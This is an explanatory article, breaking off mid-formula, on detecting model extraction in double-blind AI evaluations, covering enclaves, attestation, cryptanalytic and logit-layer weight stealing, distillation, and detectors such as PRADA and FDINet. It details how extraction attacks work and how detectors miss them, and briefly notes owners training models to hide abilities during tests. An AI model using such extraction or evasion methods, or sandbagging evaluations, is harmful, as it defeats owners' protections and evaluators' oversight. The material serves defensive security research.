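# Detecting model extraction during confidential AI evaluations without showing the queries to the model owner

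## Why hiding the evaluator's queries removes the usual defence against copying

Companies that build large AI models let outside organisations, called *evaluators*, test their models for dangerous abilities, for how readily they refuse harmful requests, or for how well they perform. The evaluator sends the model a set of questions or tasks, called test items, and scores the answers. The *model owner*, the company or state that holds the model, usually runs it on its own machines and gives the evaluator access through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's reply.

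In a *double-blind evaluation*, the owner does not see the test items, and the evaluator does not see the model's weights, the learned numbers (also called parameters) that determine its behaviour. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports such a test, which Google DeepMind and its partners ran on a Gemini model in 2026. The arrangement protects the test but makes it harder for the owner to detect copying. Anyone who can query a model can try to copy it, and owners normally catch this by looking at the queries.

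### Copying a model through its answers

*Model extraction* means using a model's answers to rebuild its parameters, or to train another model that behaves like it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes aims ranging from imitating the target's outputs to recovering its exact weights.

For very simple models, exact recovery is school algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability. If the attacker chooses an input $x_i$ and reads off the probability $y_i$, the answer yields one equation in the unknown weights $\theta$:

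$$\sigma(\theta^{\mathsf{T}} x_i) = y_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the squashing function. Enough equations pin down every weight, and Zhao and colleagues put the price at one to four queries per parameter. Deep neural networks resist this treatment, because the equations become too hard to write down and solve. So the usual way to copy a large language model is cruder: collect a great many questions with the model's answers, and train a second model on the pairs.

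That training method is called *distillation*, and it is not improper in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges before accusing three Chinese laboratories of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. A laboratory distilling its own model and a rival distilling the same model might send identical prompts. They differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the answers afterwards, which the prompts don't reveal.

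### How an owner normally watches for it

A party's *query stream* is the sequence of inputs it sends to a model. An owner that runs its own API sees every query stream in full, so it can log the queries, search them for patterns, limit how fast a customer sends them, and degrade its answers to customers it suspects of copying the model.

A search for copying has to cover many queries at once, because a single prompt seldom reveals it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send that prompt, but it suggests copying when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The signs Anthropic lists are a huge volume of queries in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that matches what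 is most valuable for training a model.

Official US advice is similar. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI urge AI companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviours, to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and to subtly alter the responses that suspected copiers receive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

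That figure comes from an owner with a full view of its own traffic. Some of the evidence in that traffic concerns who is sending the queries, such as linked accounts, shared payment methods, internet addresses and suspicious timing, and the rest is in what the queries contain. Evidence about the sender helps little in an external evaluation, because there is only one evaluator, the owner knows its name, and it doesn't need fake accounts. Nearly everything useful is therefore in the content of the queries, which a double-blind evaluation is designed to hide. The owner can still cap the number of queries without reading them, but it cannot distinguish a long honest test from a slow attempt at copying by the count alone.

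### Why the evaluator hides its questions

The usual reason for hiding an evaluator's queries from the model's owner is *contamination*. Test items get into the data that trains the next model, and that model's score then reflects memory. Isaac and colleagues compare it to a student who has glimpsed the exam paper. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers who test a model through an API may be handing over their questions under terms that let the company train on user conversations. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published evaluations in which 42 percent of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another result that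 contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

An owner that knows the test can deliberately cheat by training the model to pass it. It could also train the model to hide an ability on the evaluator's particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks, the danger that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives as the main reason for secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and that let the emission controls underperform outside the test. Volkswagen could do that because it knew the test procedure in detail. Some test items are also dangerous in themselves, such as questions about cyberattacks that a government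 would not want to see leak.

Evaluators have relied for years on contracts and promises not to keep logs. These help, but an evaluator cannot check whether the owner is keeping the promise. Bucknall and colleagues note that the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set, because they thought exposing questions to commercial APIs could leak them.

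Hiding the evaluator's methods from the model owner can also make an evaluation less effective. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but argue that most of the benefit would remain if owners gave evaluators more information and received less in return. That seems right for tests whose value depends on surprise, but less convincing for open-ended searches for flaws, where the two sides' engineers may need to talk.

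### Why the owner hides its weights, and the problem that results

Owners refuse to give the evaluator a copy of the model, which would let the evaluator run the test privately on its own hardware. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that the weights of the most advanced models represent an investment of tens of millions of dollars. A competitor who obtained the weights may have the whole product, and anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

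Bucknall and colleagues set out this standoff in the notation of sets. Let $I_M$ be everything the model owner knows and $I_E$ everything the evaluator knows. Each side has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of things it requires from the other: $R_E \subset I_M$ for the evaluator, $R_M \subset I_E$ for the owner. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something that the other wants to keep. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when this happens in both directions:

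$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

Evaluators would like to see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, its internal activations, details of its architecture and training, and sometimes a version without safeguards. Owners have reasons to withhold all of these.

The right-hand overlap matters more here, and it is odder because the owner has no real need to read the test items. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and owners usually get it by watching what the evaluator does, which exposes the items. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, so in their terms the owner could have the assurance without seeing the items. If something trustworthy could confirm that a query stream is not extraction without passing on the stream, the overlap would shrink to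 almost nothing. They briefly suggest detecting extraction automatically from the systematic sampling it requires, but label the idea hypothetical.

A neutral person or institution could do the vouching, if both sides can find one they trust with both secrets. Another option is to rely on cryptography alone. In secure multi-party computation, two machines exchange scrambled messages and jointly compute a result without either learning the other's input, but the process is slow. Rajore and colleagues timed a small language model, Llama2-7B, on a publicly available test set. Each item took 12.3 seconds under multi-party computation, compared with 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine that both sides had to trust and 0.054 seconds on a machine with special hardware protection. This difference largely explains why the practical proposals rely on hardware.

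### Enclaves and attestation

The hardware is an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small encrypted computer inside a computer. The processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who pulled out the memory chips would therefore find only scrambled data.

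Isolation alone does not protect the test items, since the program inside the enclave could secretly send them to the owner. The second safeguard is *attestation*, a signed report from the hardware stating exactly which software the enclave is running. In the process Trask and colleagues describe, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. The processor signs the collected hashes with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. The report also includes a number the user has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report, and a public key that ties the user's encrypted connection to that particular enclave.

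A fingerprint is useful only if someone knows which program it identifies. The developers therefore publish source code that always compiles to the identical program, and each side, or an auditor it trusts, rebuilds the program and compares the fingerprints. The owner sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test items only if every fingerprint matches.

All this establishes which program is running, but people still have to read the program to decide whether to trust it. For instance, an enclave that accepts remote logins could produce a valid report and then let an administrator change the code.

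Trask and colleagues illustrate the use of such a machine with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program, check that an enclave is running it, and each send in their balance. The program prints who has more money, deletes everything and shuts down.

### An inspector that both sides approve, and who might cheat

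Because the owner can no longer inspect the query stream, the proposal is that a program inside the enclave would inspect it instead. Both sides read and approve this program, the *detector*, beforehand. Its output to the owner is the *alarm*, ideally a single bit indicating whether the stream looks like extraction. The alarm, the evaluator's scores and any transcripts make up the *release*, which is everything that leaves the enclave for either party. The question is whether the detector can replace the owner's own inspection.

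The enclave stops the evaluator from reading the weights out of memory, but does not by itself limit what the evaluator might learn from the model's answers. Schnabl and colleagues, whose design also lets users prompt the audited model inside an enclave, concede that extraction through those prompts "remains a residual gap". In the 2026 pilot, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so it could not have looked for copying in them.

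A detector has to hold up against several parties, whose interests conflict:

- The evaluator may be the copier. It could mix extraction queries into a real test, or a dishonest employee or an intruder could do so without the organisation's knowledge.
- The owner may use the detector to learn the test. Suppose it proposes a rule that happens to fire on questions about virology. The alarm then tells it whether the test contains any.
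- Whoever hosts the hardware may attack it. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, the owner or the evaluator launches the enclave, perhaps on a cloud company's machines, and gains only one special privilege by doing so, the power to switch it off. The company that runs the machines is the one with physical access to them. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves, among them side channels, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.
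- The chip's manufacturer vouches for the whole arrangement. Trask and colleagues are frank that the guarantee assumes the manufacturer and the host do not collude.

These roles can coincide. In the pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud that hosted the enclave.

How much this matters depends on the parties. A company and a friendly testing institute under the same courts can sign a contract, and Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly address some of the extraction risk. Direct competitors are in a worse position because each would profit from breaking the agreement. Rajore and colleagues imagine such a case, in which firms test their models on one another's internal benchmarks.

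The problem is hardest between rival states, because neither side could count on a court to enforce an agreement. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. An American owner that believes this would not admit a Chinese evaluator just because it promised not to copy the model, and the evaluator would have little reason to believe the owner's assurance that it kept no logs.

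The hardware gives such rivals stronger assurance than a promise, but they must still agree on whose chips to use. They could run the evaluation separately on chips from several makers, so that each rival could believe the result from the maker it trusts. Schnabl and colleagues point out that every additional enclave holds the same secrets, so a breach of any one of them would be enough to leak those secrets.

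## What an evaluator could extract, and what it would need to see

An evaluator that wanted to copy a model might seek its exact parameters, one part of it, or only its behaviour. Each aim requires a different kind of query and answer, so an owner that controls what leaves the enclave can rule out some of these aims before any detector runs.

### Exact parameters

The algebra that recovers a logistic regression fails on deep networks, but cryptographers have found another way to extract networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is an artificial neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate within each small region of inputs, and the rate changes only at the edges between regions, where some neuron switches on or off. Cryptographers use these edges to recover the weights.

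Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, describe the standard attack, which Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published in 2020. The attacker picks two inputs, $t_l$ and $t_h$, with midpoint $t_m$, and checks whether the output $f$ at the midpoint is the average of the outputs at the ends:

$$\left|f(t_m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(t_l) + f(t_h)\big)\right| < 10^{-8}$$

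If the output isn't linear between two inputs, an edge lies between them, and the attacker repeatedly halves the interval to find it. The attacker then moves the input by a hundred-thousandth or a millionth to either side of the edge, in one direction after another, and measures how much the output's rate of change jumps. In a network with one hidden layer, the jump equals $\pm v_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the list of weights feeding neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight on that neuron's output. This gives the neuron's weights up to sign and scale, and further tests determine the sign. In deeper networks, the attacker recovers the first layer, then treats it as known and repeats the process on the next.

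The 2020 attack took about 3 million queries to extract a network of 100,000 parameters, and it assumed that the attacker knew the number and width of the layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption and recovered every network they tried, using between about 280,000 and 14 million queries. An image classifier with roughly 55,000 parameters took the most queries.

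Such a query stream consists of numerical inputs packed along straight lines and differing by tiny amounts, which would be hard to pass off as a test. These queries have no direct equivalent for a language model, because it reads text in whole *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and an evaluator can't change a prompt by less than one token.

The attacks also need very precise answers. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks, so they do not apply to the larger 16-bit image models the paper studies. Rounding the answers is only a partial defence. Noman and colleagues stopped the 2020 attack in all nine trials by rounding outputs to 32 bits, but then designed an attack that takes the largest steps it can and counts how many rounding levels the output climbs. On networks with one hidden layer, this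 new attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits and one of six at 16 bits.

Recovery becomes much harder when the attacker sees only a label, such as "cat", and no score. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some neurons stay on for practically every input, and that finding an input to switch one off can take exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) add in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a copy can agree with the original's predictions without having the same parameters. On the published evidence, exact recovery of a frontier language model is therefore unlikely.

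### The last layer of a language model

A language model's final step is much more exposed. Before choosing each token, the model holds a list $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is called the *hidden size* and usually runs to thousands. It multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Every list of scores is a mixture of the same $d$ columns of $W$, and the vocabulary is far larger than $d$. An attacker that collects more than $d$ lists will therefore find that only $d$ are independent, which reveals the hidden size. The lists also reveal $W$, up to a change of coordinates.

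In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. This attack no longer works either, because it depended on a setting that let customers raise or lower a chosen token's score. An attacker could suppress one token at a time and work out its score from the change in the top token's probability. If the attacker sees only that one probability, the attack needs about $d$ queries for each token in the vocabulary, or about 410 million for a hidden size $d$ of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000.

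Most providers have since withdrawn the setting, and those that still show probabilities generally show only the probability of the token the model produced. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these restrictions help. They searched for prompts that make the next token nearly random, using Chinese characters, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. They sent 20,000 such prompts up to a million times each, until enough of the prompts had produced enough of the same tokens. Across 32 open models, their estimates of the hidden size were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four. A reasonable estimate took between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ tokens and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. It gave the hidden size but not the layer.

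No evaluator could hide twenty billion such calls in a test. Ellis and colleagues used fewer queries to infer other facts about the model from the delay before it starts to answer. This delay grows with the model's number of layers, its hidden size and the square of the prompt's length. From timings covering 10 million tokens, they estimated the number of layers and parameters of larger models, with a typical error of about 50 percent. An evaluator that receives its results only after the whole test has finished does not see the individual delays.

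### A student trained on the answers

Training a student model requires only text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama as student. With 1,000 queries each, the students averaged between 56 and 61 percent on six standard tests. The simplest method, which trains on the teacher's unmodified answers, did almost as well as the best.

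They then ran four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and more queries did not reliably help. With the simplest method, the student's accuracy stayed about the same, but its answers resembled the teacher's much less at 10,000 queries. Another method lost accuracy between 1,000 and 10,000. The student was already a capable assistant from the same family as the teacher, so it may have had little left to learn from these questions, and the results don't show that a hundred answers are enough to copy a model. The real copying that Anthropic describes involves tens of thousands of prompts aimed at a single ability.

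Such queries can look harmless even when viewed together. Liu and colleagues took many of their queries from public benchmarks, and the queries from the simplest method were hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

### How much a release can carry

Suppose an evaluator runs 5,000 items and marks each one pass or fail. If only the total score leaves the enclave, it can take 5,001 values, from 0 to 5,000. The most information it can carry is

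$$\log_2 5001 \approx 12.3 \text{ bits}$$

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A separate result for each item carries at most 5,000 bits, the size of about a hundred words of plain text. If the evaluator also receives the model's answers, at 1,000 tokens each, it leaves with 5 million tokens of training text. Adding the model's score for every word in a 100,000-token vocabulary, at every position, brings a further 500 billion numbers.

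| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry | Extraction still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 12.3 bits | No copy; at most an isolated fact about the model |
| Pass or fail for each item | 5,000 bits | No useful copy; a map of strengths and weaknesses |
| Transcripts | 5 million tokens of text | Training a student |
| Transcripts with full token scores | The same text and 500 billion numbers | Training a student; recovering the hidden size and final layer |
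| Internal activations as well | Depends on how many layers | All of the above, and possibly the weights of other layers |

The first two limits hold whatever happens inside the enclave. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains over a trillion bits, so even a scoring program that could read the weights directly could not leak them through a score. A rigged program could still leak a fact about the model, for example by reporting exactly 4,096 passes when the model's hidden size is 4,096, which is one reason for both sides to read the scoring program beforehand. The limits also add up over repeated tests, so a hundred total scores can carry 1,230 bits.

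Another reason item-by-item results are poor training material is that the evaluator wrote the test and usually has the answer key. A pass only confirms that the model produced an answer the evaluator already knew, so a student model would learn very little from it.

Transcripts are different because five thousand answers are five times as many as Liu and colleagues used in their main comparison. A student model trained on them would learn mostly what the test covers, but in a test of dangerous abilities, that may be what the owner least wants anyone to copy.

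An evaluator that receives full token scores could run an entirely honest test, keep the results, and extract the final layer's parameters afterwards, which no detector of suspicious queries could catch. The first token of each answer alone supplies 5,000 lists of scores, more than the 4,096 needed to reveal a hidden size of 4,096, and 5 million positions would be more than enough for any larger model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a procedure for computing the final layer's parameters from such lists. If only the probability of each token the model produced were released, the evaluator would again need the enormous query counts of Ellis and colleagues.

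Activations, the values that pass between a model's layers, would remove the main obstacle to exact recovery, which is that the attacker cannot see what goes into and comes out of each layer. Where it can see both, finding the weights of a purely linear step is ordinary algebra. In practice the work can still fail. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack privileged access to activations, gradients and even the target's parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network it recovered 51 to 57 neurons when the network used a variant called Leaky ReLU, and none when it used ordinary ReLU. (Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the inputs or weights.)

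### Why evaluators ask for more than a score

Releasing only one number from each evaluation would limit extraction, but evaluators resist this because a score is a weak basis for judging safety. A model that fails most of a test on cyberattacks may lack the skill or may have refused to answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reading the model's reasoning helps to tell these cases apart.

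An evaluator can measure rare behaviour with fewer queries if it can read the model's output probabilities. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a short dangerous answer, an evaluator that can only sample will see that answer about once in a thousand tries, whereas reading its probability reveals the chance immediately.

The argument for internal access is that some problems may never show up in a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing by questions alone to biology without a microscope. They list methods that need activations or gradients, such as searching for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes *black-box* access, where the evaluator can only send queries and see outputs, as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

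Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2, or grey-box access, can add token probabilities, some activations and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. AL3, or white-box access, gives full access to activations and gradients. They acknowledge that token probabilities can reveal the model's hidden size and that white-box access might let an evaluator recover embedding layers or even weights. But they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think safeguards can contain the risk.

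Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of different types of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its access-risk matrix rates the risk of model theft, which includes distillation, as medium for query access and high for read access to the model's internals. It gives no theft rating for evaluation results alone.

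That ordering agrees with the arithmetic above, but the query category is too broad to guide a decision about what to release. It gives final answers, raw reasoning and logits the same medium rating, although they permit quite different attacks. The rating is also debatable, because the report reserves "high" for access that is the primary mechanism of an attack, and query access surely is the primary mechanism of distillation. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to revision. There is also disagreement about where raw reasoning belongs, since Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access and the RUSI report moves it up to AL2.

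RUSI's recommended controls include logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their query patterns. In a double-blind evaluation the owner can do neither, so its protection depends more on what the enclave releases. Some kinds of deeper access don't require releasing much more. Tlaie and Farrell describe how an evaluator could run its own analyses on a model without being able to copy the parameters. A program that looks for backdoors, for example, could read the activations inside the enclave and release only its findings. Transcripts are harder to replace with a program's findings, because evaluators read them partly to notice failures that nobody thought to write a program for. The owner therefore most needs a working detector when an evaluation releases transcripts.

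## How query-stream detectors work

A detector reduces a batch of queries to a single number and raises an alarm if that number crosses a threshold. The designs differ mainly in how they compute the number. A detector's *detection rate* is the share of extraction attempts it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of honest evaluations it flags. A stricter threshold usually raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. In the experiments below, the honest queries represent ordinary customers, not evaluators, so the false alarm rates may not apply to an evaluation.

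Most early detectors protected image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". These detectors are now mainly of historical interest, but the first detectors for language models borrowed their methods. People who copied image classifiers got their queries in three ways. Some repeatedly made small changes to a few real pictures to find where the label changed. Others used photographs from public collections, and still others generated pictures, either as random noise or with a neural network. A detector that reliably catches one kind of query may completely miss another.

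### Comparing the queries with one another

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a detector of the same name, which examines the distances between the pictures a customer submits. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to do much the same. A copier who makes each new picture by shifting an old one by a fixed step produces the same distance repeatedly, which puts a spike in the curve.

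For each new query $x_i$, PRADA takes the label $c$ that the model assigned and finds the closest earlier query with the same label:

$$d_i = \min_{y \in G_c} \lVert x_i - y \rVert$$

Here $G_c$ is a set of earlier queries labelled $c$. To save memory, PRADA leaves out of this set any query that lies very close to one already in it. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic on the rest:

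$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

The $d_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the $a_i$ are constants derived from the expected positions of sorted values drawn from a bell curve. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the distances fit a bell curve well. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$.

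Five distances are far too few for real use, but they show how the arithmetic works. The constants for $n = 5$ are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646. Suppose an honest customer's distances are 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The numerator is $(0.6646 \times 6 + 0.2413 \times 2)^2 \approx 19.98$ and the denominator is 20, so $W \approx 0.999$. Suppose a copier instead sends one new picture and four that each differ from an earlier one by the same step, giving distances of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The numerator is $(0.6646 \times 10)^2 \approx 44.2$ and the denominator is 80, so $W \approx 0.55$. If the alarm goes off when $W$ is below 0.95, only the copier triggers it.

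Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. On the digits, with a threshold of 0.96, it raised no false alarms and detected two attacks that alter pictures, one after 120 queries and the other after 130. Both attacks start with 100 real pictures, so PRADA detected them within 30 queries of the first altered one. It detected another attack, which starts with 5,000 random images, at query 5,560.

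On the traffic signs, PRADA gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.87, but it never detected an attack that alters pictures in large steps. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but PRADA then also flagged many honest streams in which a car takes similar pictures of the same sign as it approaches.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts near-duplicate queries directly. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* had already described storing a customer's past queries and searching them for suspicious similarity, as a defence against people who keep adjusting a picture until a classifier mislabels it. According to 张's 2023 seminar slides, *深度神经网络模型窃取检测*, SEAT first trains a similarity encoder on ordinary data. This network turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives a picture and its slightly altered copy nearly the same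 list. SEAT then counts the pairs of queries whose lists are closer together than a set cut-off and raises an alarm if there are more such pairs than honest customers produce.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of queries. Fifty queries make 1,225 pairs and 500 make 124,750, so a long stream gives SEAT far more to count.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested SEAT and PRADA against six attacks on four image classifiers. With batches of 500 queries, SEAT caught 69 to 91 percent of the batches of altered pictures and 75 to 90 percent of the batches from picture-generating networks, with false alarm rates between 0 and 4 percent. It caught at most 65 percent of the batches of borrowed photographs, and none when the target was a face classifier. With batches of 50, it caught at most 43 percent for any attack. PRADA caught nothing at 50 queries because it does not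 start until it has 100 distances.

At 500 queries on traffic signs, PRADA flagged 97 percent of the batches of altered pictures, 9 percent of the honest batches, and at most 1 percent of the batches of borrowed photographs. It was therefore less likely to flag a copier who used borrowed photographs than an honest customer. Someone who downloads a varied set of photographs doesn't need to alter them, and comparing those queries with one another reveals little.

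### Comparing the queries with the model's training data

Several later designs compare the queries with the model's training data. They assume that honest customers send roughly the kind of input the owner built the model for, while copiers, who lack the training data, send other kinds.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. Each list has 32 numbers and is a point in the network's *latent space*. Pal and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the owner's training pictures and on the same pictures mixed with random noise, so that it placed the two kinds in separate regions of the latent space. Extraction queries then tend to land near the noisy pictures, although the autoencoder was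 never trained on extraction queries. VarDetect keeps each customer's latest 100 queries and measures how far they lie, as a group, from the training pictures.

Its measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, a standard way to judge whether two sets of points come from the same source. For a set $X$ of $m$ points and a set $Y$ of $n$ points, the usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

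The function $k$ scores how similar two points are. A common choice is $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, with $\sigma$ setting how quickly it falls. The formula adds the average similarity within $X$ to the average similarity within $Y$, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets.

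If both sets come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For example, if each average is 0.3, the result is $0.3 + 0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0$. If the customer's queries are more alike (0.5) and resemble the training pictures less (0.2), the result rises to $0.3 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. VarDetect averages a close variant of this formula over many small random samples.

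Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on three classifiers, for clothing, traffic signs and house numbers, and recorded whether each kind of traffic set off an alarm, but not how often. At a threshold of 0.5, altered pictures, borrowed photographs and random noise set off the alarm on every classifier, and honest traffic never did. The range of thresholds that worked this well was fairly narrow. At 0.25, VarDetect also flagged honest customers on two of the three classifiers if they sent pictures of a related type missing from the training data, such as other traffic signs. At 1.0, it missed borrowed photographs on two of the three.

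They then blocked every customer who crossed the 0.25 threshold and measured the accuracy of the resulting copies. When copiers used borrowed photographs and had a budget of 100,000 queries, blocking cut the accuracy of the copied traffic-sign classifier from 94 percent to 7 percent. But a copy of the clothing classifier made from altered pictures still reached 75.5 percent, against 84.7 percent without the detector, so a correct alarm can still come too late to prevent a useful copy.

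FDINet, the detector that Yao and colleagues built, looks inside the model. For each class, they pick training pictures that the model classifies with high confidence and call them anchors. When a query $x$ arrives and the model labels it $c$, FDINet measures how far the query's activations lie from those of each anchor in that class:

$$\mathcal{I}_j^{\,l} = \lVert F^{\,l}(x) - F^{\,l}(x_{c,j}) \rVert$$

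where $F^{\,l}$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ and $x_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th anchor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used 100 anchors and five layers, so each query produces 500 distances. A small classifier turns these into a verdict on the query, and FDINet averages the verdicts over a batch.

With 50 queries, the detector caught 80 to 100 percent of attack batches across all six attacks and four datasets, with false alarm rates of at most 4.1 percent. With 500 queries, it raised no false alarms, but its lowest detection rate was still 80 percent.

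These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Yao and colleagues trained its small classifier to recognize extraction queries using pictures from public collections. On three of the four datasets, they used the same collection that supplied the copier's borrowed photographs, though not the same pictures. A real owner wouldn't know which collection a copier was going to use. FDINet still caught 84 and 97 percent of the two borrowed-photograph attacks on the face classifier, where the collections differed, so the overlap does not explain all of its success. 张 describes an earlier classifier with a similar weakness. It distinguished honest from borrowed pictures with more than 90 percent accuracy on other targets, but only about 60 percent on Caltech, a collection of everyday objects, because some of Caltech's pictures resembled the borrowed ones.

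Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, avoid training a detector at all. Their method, ADD, keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries and runs them through the part of the owner's model that turns pictures into features. It then sorts the queries by predicted class and compares each class with the training pictures of that class. The comparison uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together:

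$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^{r} - \mu_c^{a} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c^{r} + \Sigma_c^{a} - 2\left(\Sigma_c^{r}\Sigma_c^{a}\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

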